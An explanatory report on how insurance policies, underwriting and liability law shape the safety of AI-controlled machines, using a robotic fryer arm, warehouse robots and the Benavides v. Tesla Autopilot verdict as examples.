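# How insurance and liability affect the safety of AI-controlled machines, from commercial kitchens to robots

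## What does an insurer cover when a business uses an AI-controlled machine?

An AI-controlled machine is a physical product whose movement or heating depends at least partly on a learned model, which is software that engineers train on examples rather than write rule by rule. Examples include cooking robots, warehouse and humanoid robots, delivery robots and driverless cars. A business that uses one around workers and customers takes on the risk that it will burn, crush or hit somebody, or start a fire. Most businesses pass a large part of that risk to insurers, which charge a premium and in return promise to pay for certain losses. Few businesses can do without insurance, because most US states require employers to insure against injuries to their staff, and landlords, lenders and trading partners commonly require cover for fire and for injuries to the public.

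Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers can require a safety certificate, a test or a record of past accidents, which gives them some influence over how businesses run dangerous equipment. For AI-controlled machines, they mostly exercise that influence through ordinary business policies written with older equipment in mind.

### A robot at the fryer

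A hypothetical fast-food restaurant installs an AI-guided robot arm at its deep fryer. Miso Robotics, a Californian company, makes such an arm, called Flippy, which hangs from a rail above the fryers. According to the company's circular for investors (Miso Robotics, 2026), a camera system classifies the food in the input bins, for instance as fries or chicken tenders, and the software then sets the cooking time and the order of tasks to match. Miso had 14 units in restaurants at the end of 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, reported a price of about $5,000 a month.

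A maker builds the machine, a model supplier provides the AI model, an integrator installs the machine at the site, and an operator, such as a restaurant, uses it in business. One firm can fill several of these roles. Miso develops most of its own models and uses NVIDIA tools to smooth the arm's motion and test in simulation. It also installs the arm and programs the menu under its standard contract, and it relies on another company, Roboworx, for nationwide service, according to Miso Robotics' *Miso Launches the Newest Flippy* (2025).

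A cook who reaches in to free a jammed basket may get burned if the arm moves. Hot oil may splash over the counter onto a customer. A basket left down too long, or oil spilled onto a burner, may start a fire, and the arm may hit the extraction hood and break. Miso warned investors that errors in its technology could seriously injure kitchen workers. But Rogelberg wrote that the latest version cuts staff contact with the fryer equipment by 90%. Robotics and Automation News (2025) added that federal rules allow employees under 18 to operate the robot, so the person nearest the oil could be a teenager. An insurer would want to compare burn counts from kitchens with and without the arm before deciding whether it raises or lowers the risk.

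### Which policy pays for which loss

No single standard policy takes in all of these losses.

| Policy | What the insurer pays for | At the fryer |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Damage to the business's own premises and equipment | A fire guts the kitchen |
| General liability | Injury to outsiders, or damage to their property, from the business's operations | Oil scalds a customer |
| Product liability | Injury or damage from a defective product | The customer also sues the maker over the arm's design |
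| Workers' compensation | Medical bills and part of the lost wages of an employee hurt at work, normally whoever was at fault | The arm burns a cook |
| Technology errors and omissions | A client's financial loss when a technology product or service fails | The restaurant sues the maker over sales lost to a bad update |
| Cyber | Losses from hacking and, in some policies, from system failure | An intruder locks the restaurant out of the robot's controls |

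The restaurant would normally buy property, general liability and workers' compensation insurance, and perhaps cyber insurance. Product liability policies and technology errors and omissions policies are for the maker, the model supplier and the integrator. One accident can lead to claims on several of these policies, because the injured person may have a claim against more than one firm.

A robot supplier's contract can specify what insurance the business must carry and which losses it must bear. Under Miso Robotics' *Master Service Agreement*, a form contract that the company filed in 2022, the restaurant must carry general liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence and $2 million a year. Miso must carry the same and show certificates of insurance before it starts work on site. The certificates prove that Miso has a policy, but they do not show whether the robot is safe.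 The restaurant also bears any loss of or damage to the robot from delivery until return, unless Miso caused it, so it needs property cover that extends to equipment it does not own. The *Master Services Agreement* (2026) of Chef Robotics, which makes robots for food production, makes the customer fully responsible for handling the system. The customer is also liable for up to $100,000 per robot if a robot is damaged or stolen because the customer failed to maintain or secure it.

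The $1 million figure is a policy limit, the most an insurer will pay. If a court awards a scalded customer $1.3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the restaurant owes the other $300,000. The yearly limit caps the total for all claims, so if three customers each win $800,000 in one year, the insurer pays the first two in full and only $400,000 to the third. Victims can collect anything above these limits only if the firm has the money or assets to pay it. Miso had $3.9 million in cash in mid-2025 and told investors there was substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business.

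A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured business pays itself. With a $5,000 deductible, a $200,000 kitchen fire costs the restaurant $5,000 and the insurer $195,000. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from cover, such as damage from a cyberattack. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk, any cover for it is called silent cover. For example, a restaurant whose fire policy doesn't mention robots probably has some silent cover for them.

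Insurers use these terms partly to manage two problems. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. A well-insured owner may put off cleaning the hood, or let cooks reach past the arm's safety sensor during the lunch rush. A deductible counters this by making the owner pay part of any loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want cover most when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. Suppose one restaurant keeps its staff behind a guard, another lets them lean in under the moving arm, and the insurer charges both the average price. The careful owner buys less cover because it is expensive for the risk, while the careless owner gets a bargain. To prevent this, the insurer assesses how risky each kitchen is before setting its price.

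### From application to claim

A restaurant owner applies for insurance, usually through a broker, by describing the business and answering a questionnaire. PHLY, an insurer, asks in its *Restaurant Supplemental Application* (2008) whether the deep fryers have shut-off controls and whether the fire suppression system complies with UL 300, a test standard for such systems. One80 Intermediaries' *Restaurant Supplemental Application* (2021) includes questions on service contracts for the suppression system and the age of the cooking equipment. For workers' compensation, ICW Group's *Restaurant / Fast Food Supplemental Application* (2024) includes questions on formal safety and accident-investigation programmes and on non-slip shoes. None of the three forms contains a question about robots.

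An owner could therefore answer every question truthfully without mentioning the arm. Whether that omission could void the policy depends on local law. In Singapore, Chubb warns applicants that they must disclose everything they know that is material to the insurer's decision, or the policy may be void. A robot arm working over hot oil would probably count as material.

Application forms for robot businesses request more detail. *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, an underwriting application, includes questions about whether a malfunction, software failure or lost connection could injure someone, whether outsiders can access the system remotely, and whether the applicant knows of any incident that may lead to a claim. The broker Consilium's *Autonomous Vehicle Application Form* requests all losses since operations began and the exposure over the same period. Together, these answers make up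 an incident record, a log of injuries, damage and near misses with the hours or miles over which they occurred. For a fryer, exposure might be measured in baskets. Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026) provides such a figure, but an underwriter would still need the number of burns and fires over those baskets to calculate an incident rate.

The application is also an insurer's first chance to ask for a certificate, meaning a third party's finding that a product meets a written standard. Miso reports that Flippy has a sanitation certificate from NSF International and an electrical safety approval from a nationally recognised testing laboratory. Neither covers how the arm moves when a cook's hand is in the way, so an insurer concerned about this could ask for a separate test.

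Next the insurer may send an inspector to check that the things on the form exist and that somebody maintains them. *Top things to cover*, a guide to inspecting commercial kitchens, recommends photographs of the cooking line, the UL 300 label and the service tags on the protection equipment. A software version is harder to photograph than a label or a dated tag, though an inspector could ask to see it on the robot's tablet.

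The underwriter then sets the premium, generally by adjusting a standard rate for the type of business. Adjusting for the restaurant's past losses is called experience rating, and adjusting for observable precautions, such as a sprinkler system or a certified safety device, is called feature rating. A single restaurant has so few serious fires that insurers can learn little about its risk from its record, which is one reason they look at equipment.

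Insurers often make the precautions they rely on conditions of the policy. In property insurance, they usually do this through a protective safeguards endorsement, an amendment that lists equipment such as the kitchen's extinguishing system. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, the business must keep the listed equipment in complete working order, leave automatic systems switched on, and tell the insurer of any impairment it knows about. Under the standard text, which Property Insurance Coverage Law (2019) reproduces, the insurer will not pay for a fire if the business had failed to meet one of the conditions beforehand. IRMI says that in most cases the failure need not have caused the fire. In 2018, a New Jersey building owner lost fire cover for having fuses instead of the promised circuit breakers, although the fuses had not caused the fire. The standard list ends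 with an open entry for any other protective system the insurer describes, so an insurer could add the robot's guard or emergency stop.

Business policies commonly run for a year, and renewal repeats much of the process. The duty of disclosure that Chubb describes applies again before each renewal, so a business that installed an arm in March should tell the insurer about it by the following January. The underwriter would find a record of the past year's stoppages and near misses most useful at renewal.

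The last step is the claim, in which the owner reports the loss and the insurer investigates the cause, checks the conditions and exclusions, and pays or refuses. Agency Checklists describes an October 2005 kitchen fire at the French King restaurant that caused $291,000 in damage after the suppression system failed to operate. The insurer advanced $15,000 two days later, investigated further, and then denied the claim under the safeguards conditions. If the kitchen had a robot, the investigator would also want its camera images and logs, and perhaps a basis for recovering the money from its maker. However, Miso's form contract gives the company ownership of the images its robot records and requires both sides to keep data on the robot's performance confidential. A restaurant might therefore need the maker's consent to give its own insurer the best evidence of what happened.

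### Why a learned controller is harder to place

A business can easily find an insurer and a policy for a fryer lift that runs a fixed program. The lift lowers the basket, waits a set time and raises it again, so an engineer can list and test every movement. The movements of an arm with a learned controller depend on what its cameras pick up, so steam, poor lighting or a new brand of frozen chicken may change what it does. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*, the same robot can also carry a different risk at two warehouses because the floor layouts differ and workers deal with it differently.

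The machine also changes after the insurer has set the premium. Miso advertises that data from every basket improves the whole fleet, and its standard contract requires the restaurant to let the company change the product, within limits. The software inspected in January may therefore be different by June, and the owner is less likely to notice that change than a new fryer.

Insurers also face the risk that one fault will cause fires across a whole fleet of machines. They can promise large sums for small premiums because kitchen fires in different towns are mostly unrelated. If 1,000 restaurants each have a 1% yearly chance of a $200,000 fire, the insurer expects ten fires and $2 million in losses a year. If the fires are independent, it will see more than 20 in a year less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 restaurants use the same robot arm, and a faulty update makes one arm in ten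 start a fire, the insurer faces 100 fires and $20 million in losses, possibly within a week. Insurers call this accumulation. Madhok, an analyst at the broker WTW, calls such scenarios speculative but notes that many organisations may depend on the same models and suppliers. She also cites Waymo's recall of 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026, after reports that some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. Nobody was hurt. With 14 fryer arms in service, the problem is tiny, though White Castle has said that it wants one in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants.

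Even if an insurer is willing to cover an AI-controlled machine, the wording of its policy may not cover every loss. In *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Garlick reports advice on this problem from Andrew Hill, who works on cyber products at WTW. Some policies apply only if a human was responsible for the act, which could limit cover when the robot's own software chose the movement. A loss can also be excluded by two policies at once. If a hacker makes a robot arm start a fire in a restaurant, the property insurer may cite its exclusion of cyber losses and the cyber insurer its exclusion of property damage, leaving the restaurant with no cover for the fire under either policy.

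Sources disagree on how many policies now exclude AI outright. Hill calls such exclusions relatively uncommon. PYMNTS reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Both can be true, since an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not put it in every policy, and Hill works in London, not the US. A few insurers have begun to sell policies written for robots. A restaurant with an ordinary package of cover can follow Hill's advice to brokers, which is to work through the likely accidents, ask the insurer which policy would cover each, and have the wording amended before an accident happens.

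## How can insurance reduce accidents when it also pays for them?

Insurance gives businesses less reason to avoid accidents, a problem called moral hazard, but an insurer can also charge careful businesses less. For a firm with little money to lose in a lawsuit, a lower premium may be a better reason to buy a safety device than the risk of being sued. Whether insurance makes accidents rarer or more common depends mostly on how much the firm stood to lose before it was insured and how much it costs the insurer to check what the firm does.

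### What a precaution is worth to the firm that buys it

Suppose that the operator of a warehouse has no insurance and is considering a sensor that stops its robots when somebody steps into their path. Let c be the yearly cost of the sensor, p0 and p1 the yearly probabilities of a serious accident without it and with it, L the loss from such an accident, and A the operator's assets. If the operator has to pay for any accident its robots cause and looks only at expected costs, it buys the sensor when

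c < (p0 − p1) × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets.

A firm's assets matter because it cannot lose more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 in liability exactly like one with $30,000 in liability.

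In a hypothetical example, a warehouse accident causes $2 million in harm, and a sensor costing $5,000 a year cuts the yearly probability of an accident from 1% to 0.4%. For an operator with more than $2 million in assets, the sensor is worth 0.6% of $2 million, or $12,000 a year, so the operator buys it. An operator with $500,000 can lose only that amount, so the sensor is worth just $3,000 a year and the operator doesn't buy it. The sensor would prevent as much harm in the second operator's warehouse, but most of the benefit would go to people whom the operator could not have fully compensated.

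This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the operator pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the sensor as reasonable care, buying it frees the operator from liability. The sensor's value to the poorer operator then rises from $3,000 to 1% of $500,000, or $5,000, which only just matches the price. Shavell showed that, in general, a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, though a firm with few enough assets will be careless under both.

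### How a policy changes the decision

If both operators have a policy that covers the whole loss above a $10,000 deductible, at the same premium with or without the sensor, an accident costs either of them $10,000. The sensor is then worth 0.6% of that, or $60 a year, so neither buys it. This is a plain case of moral hazard for the richer operator, which would have bought the sensor without insurance. The poorer one would have gone without it anyway, but the policy also removes its reason to take cheaper precautions. A $2,000 training course that worked as well as the sensor would have been worth buying without insurance, but under the policy it too is worth only $60 a year.

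Raising the deductible is of limited help, because it would have to exceed about $833,000 before the sensor paid for itself, and the poorer operator owns less than that. Deductibles work better against frequent accidents. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Someone with $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution reduces their expected loss by $1,200 (3% of $40,000), which is more than it costs.

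If the insurer can confirm that the sensor is installed, it can reward the operator directly. The sensor reduces expected yearly payments by $11,940 for the insurer and by $60 for the operator, through the deductible. If the insurer passes on its whole saving, the operator's benefit is again $12,000 a year, which gives both operators a reason to spend $5,000.

| Operator's assets | Yearly accident probability with no insurance | With a flat premium | With a discount for a verified sensor |
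|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2 million | 0.4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| $500,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the harm that insurance prevents minus the harm it causes through moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. In the table, insurance has a net regulatory effect only for the poorer operator. For the richer one, the discount only offsets the harm that the policy would otherwise have caused. Insurance can reduce harm below the level in a market without it only if something was already keeping firms from taking enough care.

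The discount also has to be large enough to justify the cost of inspection. If an annual inspection costs $8,000 and the operator pays for it, the sensor and inspection together cost $13,000 for a benefit of $12,000, so the operator goes without. Shavell expected insurers to find physical devices easier to verify than people's behavior. An insurer can fairly easily check that a sensor is bolted to a robot, but it is much harder to check whether the night shift tapes over it.

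A cheaper method is to check only after an accident. If four in every 1,000 policyholders with the sensor have an accident in a year, investigating each at $8,000 comes to $32 per policy. Shavell noted that a policy can give customers the right incentive if it pays only when they took a specified precaution. The protective safeguards conditions in kitchen fire policies work this way. Such conditions are less effective with a judgment-proof firm. If the poorer operator skips the sensor and the insurer refuses to pay for an accident, the operator loses $500,000 at most. At a 1% chance of an accident each year, that is an expected loss of $5,000 a year, no more than the price of the sensor. The injured person would also have to collect from a firm that cannot pay.

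### Why the poorer operator would not buy cover unless it had to

All this assumes that the poorer operator has a policy, which it probably would not buy voluntarily. Leaving aside the deductible and the insurer's costs, full cover without the sensor would cost 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. Without cover, the operator's own expected loss is only $5,000 a year. The other $15,000 of the premium would pay for harm that its victims now bear. A firm that dislikes risk might pay more than $5,000 for cover, but Shavell proved that even such a firm will buy none if its assets are below some level.

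If the operator must carry full cover from an insurer that can verify the sensor, it pays $20,000 a year without the sensor or $13,000 with it ($8,000 for the insurance and $5,000 for the sensor), so it buys the sensor. This requirement can come from a contract instead of a law. Miso's contract requires restaurants to carry $1 million of liability cover, which has some of the same effect.

But if insurers cannot observe how careful firms are, Shavell's model predicts that firms with compulsory full cover take no care at all, because they no longer risk even their own assets. Actual firms would still have some reason to be careful, because a claim can raise next year's premium. The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which keeps their own money at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement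 can shut out firms with few assets. A $2 million minimum would close the poorer warehouse, even though it might easily afford $13,000 a year for insurance.

Compulsory cover can also reduce accidents even if the insurer can't observe how careful the operator is. If the premium rises with each robot or hour of use, the operator pays for the expected harm from running more robots or running them longer. Some firms would then decide that a tenth robot in a crowded aisle isn't worth having. An insurer can count robots and hours more easily than it can judge how carefully staff work around the machines.

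### Why an insurer would want fewer accidents

Insurers would have no business in a world without accidents, but they gain from preventing them during a policy year because they keep whatever part of the premium they don't pay out. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), add that an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Lower premiums also bring in businesses that could not afford cover before. Trout adds that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, and that a firm's willingness to accept a precaution may show that it is a good customer.

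These motives are weaker when a precaution takes years to pay off. Suppose guard rails cost $30,000, last five years and reduce expected losses by $12,000 a year (again, invented numbers). They would prevent $60,000 in expected losses, twice their price. An insurer that paid for them would save $12,000 in the first year, but at renewal a competitor could offer the safer warehouse a lower premium. The first insurer would have to match that premium or lose the customer, so it would not recover the full $30,000. Trout regards this as a general problem in competitive insurance markets and cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

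### The tools

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as cause it, and they list the tools insurers use to reduce it. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, gives a similar list and applies it to insurance for drivers, doctors, lawyers, company directors and gun risks.

Deductibles, experience rating and feature rating work through financial incentives. The invented warehouse shows that experience rating can do little about severe accidents at a single site. An operator with the sensor has a 96% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 90% for an operator without it, so the insurer learns very little from even ten accident-free years. Minor injuries are more frequent and may be more informative, especially at a large employer.

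Pricing also lets the operator decide whether to take a precaution, which a safety regulation usually does not. If an awkward layout raises the cost of the sensor to $20,000, the operator can decline it and pay the higher premium. In their condensed article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a tax on the harm that an activity is likely to cause. They add that an insurer loses money if it sets this charge wrongly, while a government agency does not. The comparison holds only for harm that the insurer covers. If a policy has a $1 million limit, the insurer has no reason to charge for harm above that amount.

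An insurer can also monitor its customers or refuse to cover them. Car insurers already offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Robots keep far more detailed records, so an insurer could in principle base its price on how often a robot makes an emergency stop, if the maker and the operator agree to share the data. Refusing cover is the harshest measure, because a business whose landlord or customer requires insurance may have to change its equipment or stop using it.

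Insurers also give advice. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings, and how workers' compensation insurers teach employers to lay out a workplace and train staff. They argue that customers know which precautions they have taken but often not how much each one reduces the risk, which an insurer can work out from thousands of claims. This argument is convincing for wet floors and forklifts but less so for a robot with a learned controller, because few insurers have many claims to learn from and the maker probably knows more about the latest software than anyone else.

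The remaining tools are private safety codes, safety research and lobbying, which deal with precautions whose benefits spread beyond the firm that pays. Ben-Shahar and Logue use the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners buy fewer than would be best for everyone, and insurers often take 20% off the premium to encourage them. A method for testing whether a robot notices a kneeling worker would have the same problem, because one maker would pay to develop it and all of them could use it. Insurers that cover many makers and operators would save money on every site if they could agree to share the cost. Lobbying avoids the need for that agreement, because a law binds every insurer's customers at once. Car insurers, for example, campaigned for compulsory airbags.

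### What insurers can correct, and when they do

Trout's framework first asks what keeps uninsured firms from taking enough care, because that determines how much insurers could improve. It then asks whether insurers have the means and the motive to do so. Trout applied it to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, which are few and mostly rich. Makers and operators of robots are more varied, so the conclusions do not necessarily apply to them.

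Trout's list of distortions includes competition as well as judgment-proofness. Safety research costs money up front, and if rivals can copy the results or reach the market sooner by skipping it, firms will do too little. An insurer that covers several competing makers has no stake in which of them wins, so it can hold them all to a minimum standard, though Trout does not expect insurers to solve the problem completely.

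Financial distress can make a firm either more or less careful. A firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, and this can make it more careful than the formula suggests. The poorer warehouse would buy the sensor without insurance if it expected to lose another $334,000 in future profits by going bankrupt. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the effect reverses if the firm is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident. Spending on safety then makes bankruptcy more likely, and the firm spends less than we would predict from its assets alone. This may well be true of a young robot company that is running out of cash.

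People also misjudge rare disasters. Trout cites research showing that they often treat very small probabilities as zero, that founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that managers who expect to leave within a few years put off spending to guard against accidents that may not happen before they go. Insurance turns the risk of such an accident into a yearly premium. Insurers also have biases and short-term pressures, but regulators make them plan for bad years. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

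According to Trout, how much of this potential insurers realise depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. The policyholder matters mainly because checking costs money. A large account can justify an engineer's visit, while small businesses get standard terms and little individual attention. People in the industry told Trout that insurers devote a disproportionate share of their effort to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, far more than the $1 million a restaurant might carry. This is a problem because small operators are the most likely to be judgment-proof. An insurer could reduce the expense by examining the robot model instead of each site. If a $200,000 test covers 1,000 identical robots, it costs $200 per robot, compared with $8,000 for a visit, although the test doesn't show how a particular warehouse uses them.

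A drawback of concentrating liability on makers is that a large one may decide not to buy insurance, which leaves no outside insurer to offer it a discount or turn it down. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, expect liability for car crashes to move from drivers to the makers of self-driving cars and their software. They recommend premiums that depend on safety standards and certification, but they also expect manufacturers to be better able than drivers to bear the losses themselves.

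When a machine burns or hits someone, the injury is usually obvious at once, unlike the harm from many other hazards. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behaviour. But with AI-controlled machines, both the technology and the law are changing, which makes insurers less effective because they can't be sure which precautions will reduce claims. Trout writes that insurers facing a new risk prefer to sell small amounts of cover, do little analysis and wait for claims to come in. They do more work beforehand if one event could cost them a great deal. For robots, that event would most likely be a fault in software shared by a whole fleet.

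Specialised insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones because they employ people who know the industry. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, do particularly well at this because the policyholders keep the savings from fewer losses and have a reason to watch one another. Safety requirements also vary with the insurance market's cycle. Insurers may drop a requirement to win a sale when they are competing hard for customers, but they can insist on it when cover is scarce. An operator might therefore face strict conditions one year and almost none two years later for the same robot.

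### Customers, workers and bystanders

Trout expects insurers to have less scope to reduce product accidents, which injure a firm's customers, than accidents that injure third parties. Customers will pay more for a safer product, and a maker with a bad reputation loses sales, so makers have reasons to be careful even without liability or insurance. These incentives are weaker if buyers can't tell how safe a product is, so Trout still sees a role for insurers in vouching for safety and paying for research that helps a whole industry.

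The distinction is useful for robots, but the victims don't divide neatly into two groups. If a robot arm burns down a restaurant, the victim is the maker's own customer, and other restaurants will hear about it. Even so, customers can't learn much from accidents this rare. If each of Miso's 14 arms had a 1% yearly chance of starting a fire, they would cause about one fire every seven years. A restaurant comparing two makers could not tell from their accidents which was safer, and would need a test or an insurer's judgment.

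A cook burned by a kitchen robot probably had no say in buying it. If injuries raise the employer's workers' compensation premium, the employer has a reason to choose a safer robot, which gives the maker a reason to build one. A small restaurant that pays the standard rate for its trade regardless of its injury record doesn't have this financial incentive. Even premiums based on injury records don't reflect all of the harm, since workers' compensation replaces only part of lost wages.

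The market protects bystanders least. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot isn't a customer of its maker or operator, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The operator may still lose customers or a city permit after bad publicity, and a driverless car that passengers trust to avoid crashes will usually avoid pedestrians too. But the interests of users and bystanders can conflict. Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that insurance for a driver's own injuries favours heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside but do more damage to everyone else. Liability insurance, they note, offsets this by charging for the damage to others. The same could be true of a heavier delivery robot that protects its cargo better.

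Trout's reasoning suggests that insurers can do more to improve safety where robots injure workers and bystanders than where they damage the buyer's property. But it doesn't suggest a large effect, because Trout places the greatest potential in rare disasters costing more than $100 million, and a typical robot accident would injure one person. A much smaller loss can be catastrophic for a small operator, such as a $2 million injury for a firm with $500,000, but insurers spend the least effort on small customers.

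A liability premium also can't discourage harm that nobody has to pay for. If a pedestrian can't prove that anyone is legally responsible for a robot's actions, the liability insurer loses nothing and has no reason to ask for a better sensor. Trout adds that when the law is vague, an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent injuries. Trout therefore expects insurance to do more for safety under clear and strict liability.

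## Who must pay when an AI-controlled machine injures someone?

Liability law determines which businesses an injured person can sue, and therefore which insurers have a reason to ask for a safer machine. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property with no duties of its own, so a claim has to be made against a person or a firm, not the robot. Someone injured by a robotic fryer arm could sue the restaurant, the maker, the integrator or the model supplier. Which of them pays depends on who got hurt, where it happened and what the firms agreed in their contracts.

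### Three accidents at the fryer

The hypothetical restaurant's robot arm could burn a cook, scald a customer or set the building on fire. The table gives the usual result for each accident in the United States, in an EU country that has adopted the new product liability rules, and in Great Britain.

| Accident | United States | EU under the new rules | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm burns a cook | The restaurant's workers' compensation insurer pays, whoever was at fault. The maker's insurer pays if the cook proves a defect. | The national accident scheme or the employer's insurer pays. The maker's insurer pays for a defect, which the court may presume. | The restaurant's employers' liability insurer pays if the restaurant was negligent, or if someone else's fault made the arm defective. The cook can also sue the maker. |
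| Oil scalds a customer | The restaurant's general liability insurer pays for negligence, and the maker's insurer for a defect. | The same, but with easier proof against the maker. | The same as in the US, but without large jury awards. |
| Fire guts the building | The owner's property insurer pays, then may try to recover the money from the maker. | The property insurer pays. It cannot use the new rules to recover the cost of purely commercial property. | The property insurer pays. It can sue the maker in contract or negligence, but not under the strict liability statute. |

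An injured person can usually collect more easily from the restaurant's insurers than from the maker's. The maker's insurer normally pays only if somebody shows that the robot arm was defective, although the maker is the firm that can redesign it.

### The burned cook

Under American workers' compensation, an injured cook receives benefits regardless of who was at fault and in exchange gives up the right to sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm. The restaurant owes no more than those benefits, however careless it was.

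The cook can still sue the maker, because the bar on suing protects only the employer. Say the burn causes $300,000 of harm, including pain and scarring, and workers' compensation pays $80,000 of it. If the cook proves a defect, the maker's product liability insurer owes $300,000, and the workers' compensation insurer can usually recover its $80,000 from the award. The whole cost then counts towards the maker's premium. If the claim fails, the cook bears the remaining $220,000, and no insurer has a reason to charge anyone for it.

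Injury claims against robot suppliers predate learned controllers. In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had gone to fetch parts by hand. His family sued the robot's maker, part of Litton Industries, and in 1983 a jury awarded $10 million. Suppliers have also won such cases. In *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), a New York appeals court dismissed an injured General Motors worker's claim against companies that had supplied a robotic loading system, largely because their components were not defective. When an employer assembles a system from sound parts, a ruling like that can leave an injured worker with only workers' compensation.

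Germany's statutory accident insurance also shields employers from most suits by injured workers. By contrast, a cook in Great Britain can sue the restaurant for negligence and claim damages for pain as well as lost wages. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, the restaurant is also liable for injuries caused by defective work equipment, even when the manufacturer was at fault. The restaurant's insurer pays the cook and then seeks to recover the money from the manufacturer. A British employers' liability insurer therefore stands to lose more from a badly designed robot arm than an American workers' compensation insurer does, and has more reason to ask about the design before the restaurant signs a contract for the arm.

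### The scalded customer

The customer can sue the restaurant for negligence. Negligence is straightforward to prove if the staff taped over a sensor or the owner put the counter within splashing distance of the oil, but harder if the arm moved in a way that nobody in the kitchen could have predicted. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the independence of an AI system can hide the human choices behind an accident, which makes foreseeability difficult to prove. Negligence claims raise the restaurant's general liability premium, so they encourage guards, training and maintenance, but they do little to make the software safer.

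To reach the maker, the customer would normally claim that the arm was defective. US courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a miswired camera on one robot arm. The maker is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. This category fits learned software badly, because every arm runs a copy of the same model and a dangerous movement may be exactly what that model produces in steam or poor light. The customer would usually have to argue instead that the design is defective.

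*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests that Florida courts use for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test resembles the calculation for the warehouse sensor, which cost $5,000 a year and prevented $12,000 of expected harm. A jury could well find that a robot without such a sensor had a defective design, so the maker's insurer has a reason to ask for one.

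Florida judges a product's design by the technical knowledge available when the maker built it, not when the accident happened. This rule is easy to apply to a fryer basket, but when a robot arm's software changes every month, lawyers will presumably argue about which date counts.

A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not otherwise know of. Restaurant staff don't need a label to know that oil is hot, but they may need one if a robotic arm can restart without notice after a jam. Warnings are cheap, so liability for missing ones may lead manufacturers to add labels more often than they redesign machines.

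An injured person may also be unable to sue the model's supplier under product liability law. The Restatement of product liability law, an influential summary for US judges, defines a product mainly as tangible property, so it covers a robot arm but may not cover a model that its maker runs over the internet. A supplier outside these rules would face only negligence and contract claims, and its insurer would have less reason to ask how the model performs near a person's hand.

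### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury applied these rules to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

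The plaintiffs argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim before trial but allowed other claims and a request for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence law firm WSHB, says that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was central to the punitive claim.

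The jury set total compensation at about $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

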